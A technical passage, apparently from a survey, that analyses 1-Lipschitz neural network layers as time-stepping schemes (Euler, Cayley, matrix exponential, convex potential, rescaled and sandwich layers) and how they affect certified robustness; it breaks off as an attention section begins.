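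The step size depends on an estimate of ‖W‖₂, and an estimate that is too low makes the step too long. Even the exact norm can make the step shorter than necessary. If W consists of the two rows wᵀ and −wᵀ and b is zero, only one ReLU unit is active at a time. The true smoothness constant is then ‖w‖², but ‖W‖₂² is 2‖w‖², so the formula allows only half the largest safe step.

Some uses call for a step strictly below the limit. At h = 2, the scalar step turns x into −x, so repeating it alternates between the two values forever. Sherry and colleagues show that a step of at most 2α/L, with α below 1, makes the layer an averaged operator, which is (1 − α) times the identity plus α times a non-expansive map. Applying an averaged operator repeatedly converges to a fixed point if it has one. This matters for image reconstruction, where an algorithm may apply the same denoising network many times.

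### Accuracy does not buy a longer safe step

Runge–Kutta methods evaluate the field at several intermediate points in each step and combine the results, which usually tracks the solution more closely than explicit Euler. However, Sherry and colleagues recall from numerical analysis that no explicit Runge–Kutta method is non-expansive for every non-expansive field and every step size. A method may instead have a number r such that, for a convex potential, every step with h ≤ 2r/L is non-expansive.

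We find r by applying the method to the scalar equation dx/dt = λx, letting λ take a different complex value at each intermediate point. One step then multiplies x by a factor that depends on the values of hλ. The number r is the radius of the largest disc centred at −r in the complex plane such that this factor has absolute value at most 1 whenever all the values of hλ lie in the disc. Numerical analysts call this property circle contractivity. For explicit Euler the factor is 1 + hλ, so r = 1 and the limit is again 2/L.

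Heun's method averages the field at the start of the step and at the point explicit Euler would reach. Its radius is also 1, so the second field evaluation does not extend the range of guaranteed step sizes. The explicit midpoint method takes half an Euler step and uses only the field at that point. Its radius is 0, so the theorem guarantees no step of any size. Sherry and colleagues point to a smooth convex potential, constructed in earlier work, on which an explicit method with radius 0 moves points apart. For a 1-Lipschitz classifier, explicit Euler therefore takes the least computation, and its guaranteed range of step sizes is at least as large as that of these two methods.

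### Why explicit Euler fails on rotations

The theorem offers no help with a skew-symmetric field Ax. There ⟨Av, v⟩ is zero while ‖Av‖² generally is not, so no inequality of the Baillon–Haddad kind can hold. An explicit Euler step gives

‖v + hAv‖² = ‖v‖² + 2h⟨v, Av⟩ + h²‖Av‖² = ‖v‖² + h²‖Av‖².

The step lengthens every difference v that A does not send to zero, however small h is. (Meunier and colleagues print this identity without the squares, which does not affect their conclusion.) Geometrically, the step follows the tangent to a circle and so ends outside it.

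For the unit rotation A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], each explicit Euler step of size h multiplies distances by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, 100 steps multiply them by 1.01^50, about 1.64. Covering the same ten units of time in 1,000 steps of 0.01 reduces the factor to about 1.05, so using more layers lowers the bound but never brings it to 1.

Ehrhardt and colleagues use the same example to introduce symplectic Euler, a method that updates one coordinate first and uses its new value to update the other. If the field is the same at every step, the energy (half the squared distance from the origin) stays within narrow limits, and at h = 0.1 the distance between two points never exceeds its initial value by more than about 5%, however many steps are taken. But a network has different weights in each layer, so approximate conservation of energy can't replace a bound on each layer. If the layers alternate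 between this rotation and its reverse, the exact flow returns every point to where it started, but 100 symplectic Euler layers stretch some distances by a factor of 1.65, about as much as explicit Euler does.

### Midpoint steps and the Cayley transform

Implicit methods evaluate the field at a point that depends on the step's own result, so each step requires solving an equation. The implicit midpoint rule uses the average of the old and new states:

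x′ = x + hA(x + x′)/2.

Let v and v′ be the differences between two inputs before and after the step. Then v′ − v = (h/2)·A(v + v′). Taking the inner product of both sides with v + v′ gives

‖v′‖² − ‖v‖² = (h/2)·⟨v + v′, A(v + v′)⟩ = 0.

The step preserves every distance exactly, for any step size. Solving for x′ gives

x′ = (I − hA/2)^(−1)·(I + hA/2)·x,

and the matrix in front of x is the Cayley transform of hA/2. The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are purely imaginary and those of I − hA/2 therefore have real part 1.

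Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, built an image-processing layer from this formula. The linear layers in image-processing networks are mostly convolutions, which slide a small array of weights, called a filter, across the image. With 64 channels (numbers per pixel) and 32 × 32 pixels, a convolution corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows, which is too large to invert at every training step. If the filter wraps around at the edges, a Fourier transform splits the problem into 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, one per frequency. Inverting them all takes about a million times fewer operations than inverting the full matrix.

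The layer still takes substantially more computation than an ordinary convolution. The method also cannot directly handle convolutions that skip pixels to shrink the image, because they discard information and have no inverse. Trockman and Kolter instead rearrange pixels into extra channels, which loses no information.

The Cayley transform can produce every orthogonal matrix except those with an eigenvalue of −1. In the plane, it rotates by 2·arctan(h/2) instead of the exact angle h, so it can approach a half-turn but never complete one. Multiplying by a fixed diagonal matrix of ones and minus ones recovers the missing matrices, but gradient-based training cannot set the signs, and Trockman and Kolter found no improvement from picking them at random.

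### The exact flow and the matrix exponential

Because the equation dx/dt = Ax is linear, its solution has a formula, and a layer can use the flow itself:

e^(hA) = I + hA + (hA)²/2! + (hA)³/3! + …

*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) applies this series to convolutions. The method takes a freely trained filter, flips it in both image directions, exchanges its input and output channels, and subtracts the result from the original. The flip and exchange transpose the filter's matrix, so the difference corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix J. The layer computes e^J applied to an image by repeatedly convolving the image with this difference filter and adding up the terms of the series.

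In practice the layer computes only the first k terms of the series. Singla and Feizi prove that the resulting error is at most ‖J‖₂^k/k! in spectral norm. With k = 12 and ‖J‖₂ ≤ 1.8, this bound is about 0.0000024, so even 1,000 such layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.0024. Explicit Euler keeps only the first two terms, so its error bound is ‖J‖₂²/2. Its failure on rotations is therefore a truncation error, which becomes negligible with ten more terms.

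Matrices with larger norms need more terms. Singla and Feizi show that the norm never needs to exceed π, since for every J some skew-symmetric matrix of norm at most π has the same exponential. In the plane, for example, turning by more than half a circle is the same as turning by less in the other direction. At norm π, 12 terms leave an error bound of 0.0019, which could compound to a factor of 1.21 over 100 layers. Unlike the Cayley transform, the exponential can produce a half-turn in the plane. Neither can produce a single reflection, because both always produce matrices with determinant 1.

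*Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) notes that the repeated convolutions are the main computational burden. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) computes the filter's exponential once and then applies it to every input as a single convolution. The combined filter is larger than the original, and standard software is fastest with small filters, so the practical speedup is limited.

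Meunier and colleagues pointed out that both layers are time-stepping schemes for the same equation. Their exact flow stops at time 1/2, while their midpoint step covers one unit of time. The mismatch doesn't affect the guarantee, and training can rescale A to compensate.

### Implicit Euler

Implicit Euler evaluates the field only at the new state, x′ = x + hX(x′). For a skew-symmetric field, the old difference is v = v′ − hAv′, so

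‖v‖² = ‖v′‖² + h²‖Av′‖².

Here, an implicit Euler step never increases the distance between two points, so it keeps the Lipschitz bound. On the unit rotation, each step divides distances by √(1 + h²), and 100 steps with h = 0.1 shrink them to 0.61 of their original length. Meunier and colleagues correctly state in their paper that the method does not preserve distances, but they mistakenly state that it increases the norm in this case. Their conference slides leave out the mistaken claim and describe the method only as hardly tractable.

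For a convex potential, the implicit step x′ = x − h∇f(x′) is the solution of a minimisation problem:

x′ = the point z that minimises ½‖z − x‖² + h·f(z).

Setting the gradient of this expression to zero gives back the equation for the step. In convex analysis the map from x to x′ is the proximal operator of hf. With v′ as the new difference and d′ as the difference between the gradients at the new points,

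‖v‖² = ‖v′ + hd′‖² = ‖v′‖² + 2h⟨v′, d′⟩ + h²‖d′‖² ≥ ‖v′‖²,

because convexity makes the middle term non-negative. The step is 1-Lipschitz for every h, and the potential needs no smoothness constant.

In exchange, the network must solve a minimisation problem for each input at each layer. According to Sherry and colleagues, this problem becomes harder as the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of W grows. In preliminary experiments by Meunier and colleagues, the results were not competitive and training took prohibitively long.

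For some matrices the problem has a closed solution, but the implicit step then gains little. Suppose the rows of W are orthonormal, so that WWᵀ = I, and σ is ReLU. Multiplying the equation for x′ by W separates it into one scalar equation per unit, and solving these gives

x′ = x − (h/(1 + h))·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

This is an explicit Euler step of size h/(1 + h), which stays below 1 however large h is. An explicit step can be as large as 2 with the same guarantee, and it doesn't require solving an equation.

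### Splitting a field into two steps

For the combined field −∇f(x) + Ax, a single explicit Euler step is unsafe. Wherever the ReLU units are inactive the potential contributes nothing, and the rotation expands. Meunier and colleagues therefore divide each layer into two half-steps, an explicit Euler step for the potential followed by a Cayley or exponential step for the rotation:

y = x − h∇f(x), then x′ = (I − hA/2)^(−1)·(I + hA/2)·y.

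If h ≤ 2/L, the step for the potential is non-expansive and the step for the rotation preserves distances, so their composition is 1-Lipschitz in either order.

Numerical analysts call this splitting. It introduces its own error, because descending and then rotating is generally not the same as doing both at once. With exact flows for the two parts, the error per step is of order h². Celledoni and colleagues reduce it to order h³ in their approximation proofs by using a symmetric arrangement: half of one flow, all of the other, then the remaining half of the first. The Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on this error, so a designer who wants only the bound doesn't need the more accurate arrangement.

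### Explicit steps for a general contracting field

A field may also contract without having a convenient split into a potential and a rotation. Suppose its one-sided Lipschitz constant is at most −c, with c positive, and its ordinary Lipschitz constant is M. Expanding the square as before, an explicit Euler step satisfies

‖x + hX(x) − y − hX(y)‖² ≤ (1 − 2hc + h²M²)·‖x − y‖².

The factor is at most 1 exactly when h ≤ 2c/M². It is smallest at h = c/M², the midpoint of this range, where the step multiplies distances by at most √(1 − c²/M²).

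The safe range vanishes as c approaches 0, so there is no guarantee for any positive step when the field is merely non-expansive. The damped rotation −cx + Ax, with A the unit rotation, shows that this limit is tight. It has M² = 1 + c², and an Euler step multiplies squared distances by exactly (1 − hc)² + h², which exceeds 1 as soon as h exceeds 2c/M². For c = 0.1 the limit is about 0.198. For c = 0.01 it is about 0.02, so covering one unit of time takes about 50 layers.

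This restriction does not apply to dynamics derived from a potential, because their Jacobian is symmetric. With a smoothness constant of 1 and a curvature of at least 0.1 in every direction, the general formula allows steps up to 0.2, while the theorem for potentials allows steps up to 2. The limit for potentials stays at 2 even if the curvature falls to zero.

### Alternating expansive and contracting steps

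Celledoni and colleagues also carry their balance between expansive and contracting phases over to discrete steps. The contracting layer is x − h₁Pᵀσ(Px + p) and the expansive layer is x + h₂σ(Qx + q), where P and Q are orthogonal and σ(u) = max(u, au) with a between 0 and 1. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the contracting layer by √(1 − 2h₁a + h₁²), the estimate for a general contracting field, and that of the expansive layer by 1 + h₂. The pair is 1-Lipschitz if

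(1 + h₂)·√(1 − 2h₁a + h₁²) ≤ 1.

For a = 1/2, the value they use, the condition allows the largest h₂, 0.155, at h₁ = 0.5. At h₁ = 1, h₂ must be 0. To allow a larger h₂, they divide each step into S equal substeps. With S = 2 and h₁ = 1, h₂ can be up to 0.309, and as S grows this maximum approaches 0.5, the value for the exact flows.

The estimate for the contracting layer is much too cautious, however, because it ignores that this layer descends a potential. The layer's Jacobian is I − h₁PᵀDP, where the slopes in D lie between a and 1. Its eigenvalues therefore lie between 1 − h₁ and 1 − ah₁, and for a = 1/2 and h₁ ≤ 1 the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 − h₁/2. The condition on the pair becomes

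(1 + h₂)·(1 − h₁/2) ≤ 1.

At h₁ = 1, this allows h₂ up to 1 without substeps. With two substeps the limit falls to 2/3, and with many it approaches 0.5. Substeps therefore shrink the safe range under the sharper estimate, and the advantage Celledoni and colleagues find for them comes from the looser bound.

Both conditions assume exactly orthogonal matrices. In the image experiments, Celledoni and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the convolutions towards orthogonality without enforcing it. A certificate for such a network would have to account for the remaining deviation from orthogonality.

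### How literally the analogy holds

Two solutions of a differential equation with a Lipschitz field never meet, so a flow is always invertible. A gradient step shares this property only while it is short. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − h∇f(x) − y + h∇f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − hL)·‖x − y‖,

and for h < 1/L the right side is positive whenever x and y differ. Different inputs then give different outputs. To recover the input x from an output z, start from any guess and repeatedly replace x with z + h∇f(x). Each repetition shrinks the error by at least the factor hL, so the procedure converges for every z.

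Invertibility can fail once h reaches 1/L. For example, the one-dimensional layer x − τ·max(0, x), for which L = 1, sends all positive numbers to zero at τ = 1. At τ = 1.5 it maps both −1 and 2 to −1, because its slope is now negative for positive x. At τ = 2 it computes −|x|. In the general case, Sherry and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of the layer's Jacobian lie between 1 − h‖W‖₂² and 1 if σ has Lipschitz constant 1. For h between 1/L and 2/L, some eigenvalues can be negative but none falls below −1, so the layer can reverse directions without stretching them.

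In higher dimensions, the convex potential layer with a single ReLU unit, a unit vector u and no offset is

x − 2u·max(0, uᵀx).

The layer leaves points with uᵀx ≤ 0 unchanged and reflects all others across the plane uᵀx = 0, so each reflected point has the same output as its mirror image. Meunier and colleagues observe that this is the Householder activation function, which researchers had introduced separately for orthogonal layers. The Jacobian is orthogonal on either side of the plane, so gradients keep their norm as they pass back through the layer, even though it maps pairs of inputs to the same output.

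The flow of the same field shrinks the component uᵀx towards zero when it is positive, but never makes it negative. A point that starts with uᵀx = 1 reaches 0.135 after two units of time, whereas a single Euler step of size 2 takes it to −1. The step is useless as an approximation to the solution, but the layer it defines is exactly 1-Lipschitz and performs a fold that no flow in the same space can perform. At the largest safe step, the differential equation still supplies the layer's structure (the minus sign, the shared matrix and the limit on h), but the network no longer approximates the equation's solutions.

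The Cayley layer differs from its flow in a similar way. Both preserve every distance, but for a rotation rate of 10, the exact flow rotates the plane by 10 radians in one unit of time, while the midpoint rule rotates it by only 2.75 radians.

Sherry and colleagues keep closer to the equation in training. They fix the total time for each block of layers, and when the weights grow so much that one step would exceed the safe limit, they divide the time into more steps. This makes the network deeper and preserves the bound, but the steps need not follow the flow accurately. For the field −x and a total time of 10, their rule requires five steps of size 2, which together turn x into −x. The exact flow would shrink x to about 0.00005 of its size. Following the flow closely would take steps well below 1/L and therefore many more layers for the same total time, and the network would lose the ability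 to fold.

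## Building the residual layer and the rest of the network

With a suitable step size, an explicit Euler step down a convex potential gives a residual layer that never increases distances. Building a classifier from such layers requires an efficient way to compute that step size. The rest of the network must also be non-expansive, because the network's Lipschitz bound is the product of the bounds of all its layers.

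### The convex potential layer and its forward pass

The layer that Meunier and colleagues derived is

z = x − (2/‖W‖₂²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

The matrix W can have any number of rows, and each row with its offset forms one unit. The activation function σ must never decrease, and its slope must not exceed 1. GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU, meet neither condition. *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025) lists slopes from −0.13 to 1.13 for GELU and from −0.10 to 1.10 for SiLU. In one dimension with W = 1, the layer x − 2σ(x) with GELU has slopes between −1.26 and 1.26. A shorter step can raise the lower end of this range to −1, but the upper end stays above 1 however short the step, because subtracting σ where it decreases pushes points apart.

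With ReLU, multiplying W and b by the same positive number does not change the layer, so large weights cannot weaken the bound. The term Wᵀσ(Wx + b) grows with the square of that number, and dividing by ‖W‖₂² cancels the growth.

The only costly ingredient is the spectral norm. Meunier and colleagues estimate it by power iteration, which starts from a random vector u and multiplies it by W and Wᵀ in turn. Each round multiplies the component of u along every singular direction by the square of its singular value, so u turns towards the direction that W stretches most. A forward pass through the layer has four steps:

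1. Compute v = Wu/‖Wu‖.
2. Replace u with Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖ and keep it for the next pass.
3. Take ⟨v, Wu⟩ as the estimate of ‖W‖₂ and set h = 2/⟨v, Wu⟩².
4. Return x − h·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

For the diagonal matrix W = diag(2, 1) and a start in the direction (1, 1), the first three rounds give estimates of 1.844, 1.988 and 1.9993 for the true norm of 2. The corresponding step sizes are 0.588, 0.506 and 0.5004, and the largest safe step is 0.5. Because the estimate approaches the norm from below, a step computed after too few rounds is slightly too long, which matters when certifying the finished network.

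During training, one round per pass is enough in practice because the weights change little between updates, so the stored u is already close to the right direction. Before evaluating the network, Meunier and colleagues run 100 rounds for each layer. Once is enough because the weights no longer change.

For images, W is a convolution, and multiplying by Wᵀ is a transposed convolution with the same filter, which standard software provides. Power iteration uses the same two operations, with u stored as an array of the same shape as the image, so the program never builds the full matrix.

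Several formulas give an upper bound on the norm of a convolution without iteration. Meunier and colleagues decided against them because a loose bound makes the layer contract too much. Suppose the bound on the norm of diag(2, 1) is too high by a factor of √2. The step then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and where both units are active the layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, 0.75x₂). This erases the first coordinate, whereas the full step would only have flipped its sign.

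### One step size for every direction

Even with the exact norm, a single step size does not suit all directions. Take W = diag(2, 1), b = 0 and σ = ReLU, and consider inputs near (1, 1). Both units are active there, ‖W‖₂² is 4, and the layer computes

(x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁ − ½·4x₁, x₂ − ½·x₂) = (−x₁, x₂/2).

Distances along the first axis stay the same, while distances along the second are halved. The first unit determines the step size, which is only a quarter of the largest safe step for the second unit.

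Where all units are active, the layer multiplies the component along a direction with singular value s by

1 − 2s²/‖W‖₂².

The factor is −1 for the strongest direction and close to 1 for very weak ones, so the layer preserves both but shrinks the directions in between. For example, with W = diag(2, √2), the second factor is zero, and inputs near (1, 1) that differ only in their second coordinate all give the same output. The layer's Lipschitz constant is still exactly 1, but only some directions attain it. A classifier that relies on the other directions has a smaller margin and therefore a smaller certified radius.

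### A separate step size for each unit

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, replace the single step size with one for each unit. Their layer is

z = x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, so unit i takes a step of size 2/Tᵢᵢ. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − WWᵀ is positive semidefinite, which means that ⟨p, WWᵀp⟩ ≤ ⟨p, Tp⟩ for every vector p.

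For the proof, let v = x − y be the difference between two inputs, and let

u = Wv and s = σ(Wx + b) − σ(Wy + b).

Since σ never decreases and has slope at most 1, each sᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, and so sᵢ² ≤ sᵢuᵢ. Dividing by Tᵢᵢ and summing over the units gives

⟨s, T⁻¹s⟩ ≤ ⟨u, T⁻¹s⟩.

Now expand the squared distance between the outputs:

‖v − 2WᵀT⁻¹s‖² = ‖v‖² − 4⟨u, T⁻¹s⟩ + 4⟨T⁻¹s, WWᵀT⁻¹s⟩.

The last term is at most 4⟨s, T⁻¹s⟩ by the condition on T, applied to p = T⁻¹s. This is at most 4⟨u, T⁻¹s⟩ by the slope inequality. The middle term cancels that bound, so the sum is at most ‖v‖².

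Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues used the slope inequality in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to bound the Lipschitz constant of an already trained network. Their method solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraint is a matrix inequality. Pauli, Koch and colleagues applied the method during training in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020), but existing solvers restrict it to fairly small networks. Araujo and colleagues avoid the solver by writing down matrices T that satisfy the matrix inequality for every W.

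The result can also be seen as a step down a convex potential. The gradient of this potential is WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b), and unit i has weight 1/Tᵢᵢ. The condition on T ensures that ‖T^(−1/2)W‖₂ ≤ 1, so the potential's smoothness constant is at most 1 and a step size of 2 is safe. Rescaling therefore changes the potential but not the time-stepping method.

With ReLU, the rescaling weights can be absorbed entirely into W and b. Since σ(cu) = cσ(u) for positive c, the layer equals x − 2W′ᵀσ(W′x + b′) with W′ = T^(−1/2)W and b′ = T^(−1/2)b. If ‖W′‖₂ is exactly 1, this is an ordinary convex potential layer with different weights. If the norm is smaller, it is the same kind of layer with a shorter step. The rescaling therefore adds little to what a ReLU layer can compute, but it changes how easily training finds weights that preserve distances.

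### Choosing the diagonal matrix

The choice T = ‖W‖₂²·I satisfies the condition and gives back the convex potential layer. Another choice needs no spectral norm at all. Write G = WWᵀ and sum the absolute values in each row:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|.

To see that this works, use 2|pᵢpⱼ| ≤ pᵢ² + pⱼ²:

⟨p, Gp⟩ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|·|pᵢ|·|pⱼ| ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|·(pᵢ² + pⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ Tᵢᵢpᵢ².

For W = diag(2, 1), G is diag(4, 1), and the formula gives T = diag(4, 1). Near (1, 1) the layer now computes

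(x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁ − (2/4)·4x₁, x₂ − (2/1)·x₂) = (−x₁, −x₂),

which keeps distances along both axes. The same happens whenever the rows of W are perpendicular to each other. G is then diagonal, T equals G, and each unit folds the space across its own plane without disturbing the others.

When the rows are not perpendicular, the formula can do worse than the single step. For W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], G is [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The row sums are 3 and 2, while ‖W‖₂² is about 2.62, so the first unit gets a shorter step and the second a longer one. In large matrices, every unit can get a shorter step. If W has 1,000 random rows of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, ‖W‖₂² is about 4, but the row sums are about 26, which makes the steps more than six times shorter than in the convex potential layer. The row sums are this large because they add the absolute values of many small inner products, whose signs largely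 cancel in G itself. The formula improves on the single step only once the rows are nearly perpendicular, through initialisation or training.

Araujo and colleagues therefore add a positive trainable number qᵢ for each unit:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|·qⱼ/qᵢ.

The same proof works with a weighted version of the inequality. In the 2 × 2 example, q = (1.618, 1) makes both entries 2.618, which is ‖W‖₂². Because the entries of q are trainable, the layer can move between separate steps and the single step.

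In their first implementation, Araujo and colleagues added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which broke the guarantee. If qᵢ itself is 10⁻⁶, Tᵢᵢ is half its proper value and the step is twice as long as intended. If the unit's row is also perpendicular to all others, the layer triples distances along that row where the unit is active. Hu and colleagues discovered the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results in October 2023. One of their repairs keeps the extra term during training and drops it for the evaluation. Another replaces each qᵢ with its exponential, which is never zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the certified accuracy of their largest network at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to 21.5%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation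 up to the stated size changes the prediction.

At radius 108/255, about 0.42, the corrected network certifies 47.3% of the images. The largest network of Meunier and colleagues, with the same number and width of layers, certifies 33.0%. The gap cannot be attributed to the rescaling alone, because Araujo and colleagues also trained five times as long and used a different loss function that rewards large margins. Their network also classifies fewer unperturbed images correctly, 73.2% compared with 78.5%. A network of almost-orthogonal layers, which are linear and have no skip connection, reached 49.0% at the same radius with the same type of loss.

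### Almost-orthogonal and sandwich layers

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, had already used the row-sum formula for linear layers. From a freely trained matrix P they compute

x ↦ PT^(−1/2)x + b, where Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(PᵀP)ᵢⱼ|.

The sums now run over inner products between columns of P. The same argument shows that PᵀP is bounded by T, so the rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. For P = diag(2, 1), this rescaling gives the identity, while dividing P by its spectral norm gives diag(1, ½).

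Training favours matrices whose columns are nearly perpendicular, although the formula does not require this. If the columns overlap, the sums are large, the rescaling shrinks the outputs, and the network cannot reach the large margins needed for a low loss. One way to satisfy the inequality is to make each diagonal entry of T − PᵀP at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Araujo and colleagues state that, among the diagonal matrices T that meet this condition, the one given by the row sums brings the rescaled matrix closest to an orthogonal one. Other diagonal matrices that satisfy the inequality can come closer, but finding the best one means solving an optimisation problem for each layer, which is impractical in large networks.

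For a convolution, Prach and Lampert compute one factor per input channel. They slide the filters of each pair of channels over one another, sum the products at every shift, and add up the absolute values. This takes the same time whatever the image size. After training, one can multiply the factors into the filter, so the layer takes no more computation than an ordinary convolution.

The almost-orthogonal layer does not include an activation function, so a designer can follow it with any 1-Lipschitz activation. A popular choice is GroupSort, which sorts the entries within small groups. The residual layers cannot use GroupSort because their proof requires each output of σ to depend on only one input, with a slope between 0 and 1, and sorting mixes several inputs.

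The sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), has no skip connection and does not come from a time step. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, write it as

z = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a trainable diagonal matrix with positive entries. A Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters.

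The slope inequality proves this bound too. Let v be the difference between two inputs, s the difference between the outputs of σ, and r = Ψs. Multiplying the inequality for unit i by the square of Ψᵢᵢ and summing gives ‖r‖² ≤ √2·⟨r, Bv⟩. The outputs differ by √2·Aᵀr, and since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

‖√2·Aᵀr‖² = 2‖r‖² − 2‖Bᵀr‖² ≤ 2√2·⟨Bᵀr, v⟩ − 2‖Bᵀr‖² ≤ ‖v‖².

The last step holds because ‖√2·Bᵀr − v‖² cannot be negative.

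Multiplying the norms would bound the layer's Lipschitz constant only by 2‖A‖₂‖B‖₂, which can be as large as 2. The joint condition on A and B rules out a constant that large, because each matrix suppresses any direction that the other passes at full strength. With ReLU, Ψ only rescales b, so it adds flexibility only for other activation functions. The table in which Brau and colleagues compare layer types omits Ψ and both factors of √2. With ReLU, the layer as printed there has a Lipschitz constant of at most ½, half of what the design allows.

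The table below lists the inequality behind each layer. The notation M ⪯ N means that N − M is positive semidefinite, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries.

| Layer | Form | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Px/‖P‖₂ + b | PᵀP ⪯ ‖P‖₂²·I |
| Almost-orthogonal | PT^(−1/2)x + b | PᵀP ⪯ T |
| Convex potential | x − (2/‖W‖₂²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b) | WWᵀ ⪯ ‖W‖₂²·I |
| Rescaled convex potential | x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b) | WWᵀ ⪯ T |
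| Sandwich | Cσ(Wx + b) | CᵀC + ΛWWᵀΛ ⪯ 2Λ |

Substituting the sandwich layer's C = √2·AᵀΨ and W = √2·Ψ⁻¹B, with Λ = Ψ², turns the inequality into an equality. Wang and Manchester show that networks of these layers can represent every network that satisfies the bound of Fazlyab and colleagues. On unperturbed CIFAR-100 test images, their network with 3 million weights was about as accurate as a rescaled convex potential network with 118 million. This result does not show how the certificates compare.

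All the residual layers so far contain a single activation function between two copies of W, whereas the blocks of an ordinary ResNet contain two or more learned layers. Juston and colleagues tried to put a skip connection around a deeper inner network. They wrote its Lipschitz condition as one large matrix inequality and enforced it with row sums, as in the formula for T. They report that the resulting network failed to learn ½·sin(x), whose Lipschitz constant is ½. Its output was close to a straight line for every optimiser, activation function and size they tried.

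They attribute the failure to the row sums, which give a loose bound for each inner layer. This looseness compounds across layers until it forces the first inner matrix almost to zero. Their conditions also rule out any correction when the skip connection leaves its input unchanged. If the skip connection multiplies its input by a and the inner network's output enters with weight c, a bound of 1 requires a² + |a|·|c| ≤ 1, so setting a = 1 forces c = 0. The convex potential layer avoids this problem because its correction has a definite sign relative to the input, information that is lost when the conditions take absolute values.

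### Changing the width and computing the scores

A residual layer has as many outputs as inputs, but a classifier has to turn thousands of pixel values into a few scores. To widen the network, Meunier and colleagues append channels filled with zeros. This preserves every distance, and the following layers can write into the new channels. To narrow it, they truncate, dropping some of the entries. This cannot increase a distance, but inputs that differ only in the dropped entries become identical. A sandwich layer can change the width by itself, since B need not be square.

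Pooling summarises each small window of an image in one number, and max pooling keeps the largest value. That value changes by no more than the largest change in any pixel, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz as long as the windows do not overlap. If they overlap, the layer may not be 1-Lipschitz. For example, when a 3 × 3 window moves one pixel at a time, a single bright pixel on a dark background appears in nine outputs, and the distance to the all-dark image triples.

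Average pooling over separate 2 × 2 windows has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so each such layer satisfies a bound of 1 but halves the margins. Multiplying its output by 2 raises the constant to exactly 1 and avoids this loss. Trockman and Kolter's rearrangement of pixels into channels needs no such correction.

The last layer computes one score per class. If it is linear, its spectral norm must be at most 1, which any of the linear constructions can ensure. Truncating the features to as many entries as there are classes also works. A third option, last-layer normalisation, scales each row of the final matrix to length 1. The whole matrix can then have a norm above 1 when rows point in similar directions. The tighter certificate for a linear last layer still holds, because it uses only the distances between rows, ‖w_y − wᵢ‖, rather than the norm of the whole matrix. For rows of length 1, this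 distance is √2 if they are perpendicular and never more than 2. Meunier and colleagues found that last-layer normalisation greatly improved every method they tested on CIFAR-100, so they applied it to all the networks in that comparison.

Some tasks need a Lipschitz constant other than 1. Wei and colleagues, for example, train networks to control physical systems, where the size of the outputs matters as well as their order. They obtain a Lipschitz bound of γ by multiplying both the input and the final output of a 1-Lipschitz network by √γ.

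The smallest network of Meunier and colleagues has 20 convolutional layers with 45 channels, followed by 7 fully connected layers with 2,048 features. The largest has 120 convolutional layers with 70 channels and 15 fully connected layers with 4,096 features. Since no part of either network increases distances, the product rule gives both a Lipschitz bound of 1.

### Why ordinary normalisation breaks the bound

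Most image classifiers also contain batch normalisation. For each channel, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of training images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and offset. Subtracting a fixed mean doesn't change the distances between points, but dividing by a standard deviation below 1 increases them. A standard deviation of 0.5 doubles the differences in a channel, and 20 such layers in a row can amplify a difference about a million times. Juston and colleagues point out that this factor depends on the data, so the designer cannot fix it in advance.

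During training, batch normalisation computes means and standard deviations from the current batch, so the output for one image also depends on the other images in the batch. After training, the layer uses stored values and is an ordinary linear map whose Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of trainable scale to standard deviation. Dividing the layer by this constant would undo the amplification of the weakest channels, which is why designers use the layer. Normalisation seems less necessary for residual layers that cannot expand distances. Meunier and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,000 convex potential layers without it.

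Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes the mean and standard deviation over the entries of a single input. Its gain has no upper limit. For a vector with two entries, it maps (0.001, 0) to (1, −1) and (0, 0.001) to (−1, 1), so the distance between them grows by a factor of 2,000. Software adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, which limits the gain, but with a constant of 10⁻⁵ it can still reach 316 in one layer. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is a projection and therefore 1-Lipschitz.

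### Attention

A transformer represents its input, such as a sentence or an image cut into patches, as a list of vectors called tokens. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information. In the simplest form, attention replaces each token xᵢ with a weighted average of all tokens,

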